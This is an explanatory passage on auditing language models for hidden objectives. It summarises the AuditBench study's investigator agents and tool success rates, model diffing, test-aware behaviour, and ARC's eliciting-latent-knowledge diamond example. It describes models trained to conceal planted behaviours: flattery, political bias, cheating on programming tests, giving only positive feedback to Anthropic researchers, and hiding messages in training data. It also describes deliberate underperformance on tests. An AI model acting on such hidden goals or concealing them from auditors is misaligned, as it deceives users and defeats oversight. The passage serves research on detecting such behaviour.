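*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game of this kind that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had a hidden objective based on reward hacking, which means getting high scores from a training system without doing what its designers wanted. Three of the four teams found the objective.

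A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore built language-model agents that carry out the investigation themselves. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that such agents also uncovered a model's hidden goal.

*AuditBench* provides many more targets, with 56 language models and 14 planted behaviours. Each behaviour is planted in four models that were trained differently. One behaviour is flattering every user, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models were also trained not to admit to their behaviour when asked.

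The investigator was an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's general instructions. In each experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it one extra tool or none. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of tool and target 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

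| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues a piece of plain text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of the target's reply, many generated openings | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the generated inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
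| Internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, another language model wrote a varied set of inputs and the investigator received all the answers. Without this help, the same prompting methods made almost no difference, partly because the investigator rarely used them. In two-thirds of the runs where it was able to make the target continue plain text, it never did so.

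The choice of scenarios also affected which behaviours the investigator found. Transcripts from the automated tester raised the investigator's success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs with models that agree with users even when the users are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 of 64 with models that put animal welfare first. Many of the standard scenarios were about sabotage, and the investigator relied on the transcripts instead of exploring for itself.

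Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the models that were easiest to investigate. In models trained more effectively not to admit the behaviour, these tools made the investigator slightly less successful than chat alone.

The success rate depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

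These figures do not show that choosing prompts is generally better than examining a model's internals, because the investigator sometimes misread useful internal evidence. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers in the test cases. An internal tool identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have done better.

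Most of the internal tools also depended on chosen inputs, because they recorded the target's activity on 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only in a particular context, those prompts may not produce the activity that would reveal it.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model. Their main results also come from one original model, Llama 3.3 70B.

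### Prompts that nobody tries

One *AuditBench* behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. An investigator who never mentions Anthropic sees nothing unusual. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out behaviours that depend on context, and that an investigator cannot identify a behaviour without observing it.

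Even the right prompt may not be enough, because one enthusiastic reply looks normal. The investigator needs to compare the replies to two prompts that differ only in where the user works.

The investigator rarely discovered this behaviour through ordinary chat, and none of the internal tools helped. But when it had the target write the user's messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made that claim itself and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one target and 14 of 16 with another. The target had supplied the rare input, as Angluin's teacher supplies the combination of a lock.

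Investigators cannot rely on such help, and they cannot try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

Random sampling gives a tester the same limited guarantee it gives Angluin's learner. If 10,000 random prompts from real use never produce the behaviour, it could still occur about 3,000 times in ten million such prompts. The guarantee no longer holds if people start using the model differently.

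An investigator who chooses prompts deliberately can find a rare behaviour much faster than one who samples them at random, but if she doesn't find it, she can't calculate a limit on how often it occurs. If she tries 10,000 prompts about politics and finds nothing, she has learned little about how the model treats a researcher who asks for feedback.

A model's output probabilities can reveal more than its answers. Suppose training has raised the probability of a revealing word from one in a million to one in a thousand. A tester who samples 100 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the word, but she would see the change at once if she could compare its probability before and after training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies this idea by exaggerating the differences between a trained model's outputs and a reference model's, so that words too improbable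 to appear in normal answers become visible. A second method in the paper examines the difference between the models' weights. Both methods need a suitable reference model, and the first also needs a prompt on which the two models differ.

### Prompts that look like tests

A model may also respond differently when a prompt looks like part of a test. If all of a tester's prompts look like this, she cannot tell from her results how the model responds to prompts that don't. More tests of the same kind do not help, just as a longer record of a room under constant heating does not show how the room responds when the heating changes.

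In a game cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough for investigators to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. In one of the *AuditBench* behaviours, the model inserts hidden messages about the welfare of AI systems, but only when a request appears to be for another model's training data. Ordinary prompting often fails to reveal this behaviour.

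With fixed weights and settings, a language model's response probabilities depend only on its input. They can differ between a test and real use only if the input differs. A tester who replays a real conversation word for word, with the same instructions and earlier messages, therefore gets the same probabilities as the real user did. This is harder when the model browses websites or runs programs, because the tester must also reproduce everything they send back.

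### Answers that nobody can check

The investigators in these experiments could eventually learn whether they were right, but in 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, in which people cannot check the cases that matter. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. They train a second program, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. An honest reporter would answer from whatever that state records about the diamond, but another reporter might answer with what a person watching the camera would believe. In every case that people can check, what they believe is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and training cannot favour one over the other on accuracy. If a thief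 takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the honest reporter says that the diamond is gone and the other says that it is there. The trainers have no correct label for this case because the picture has fooled them too. Choosing the simpler reporter may not help either, because translating an unfamiliar internal state into human terms could take a more complicated program than predicting what a person would believe.
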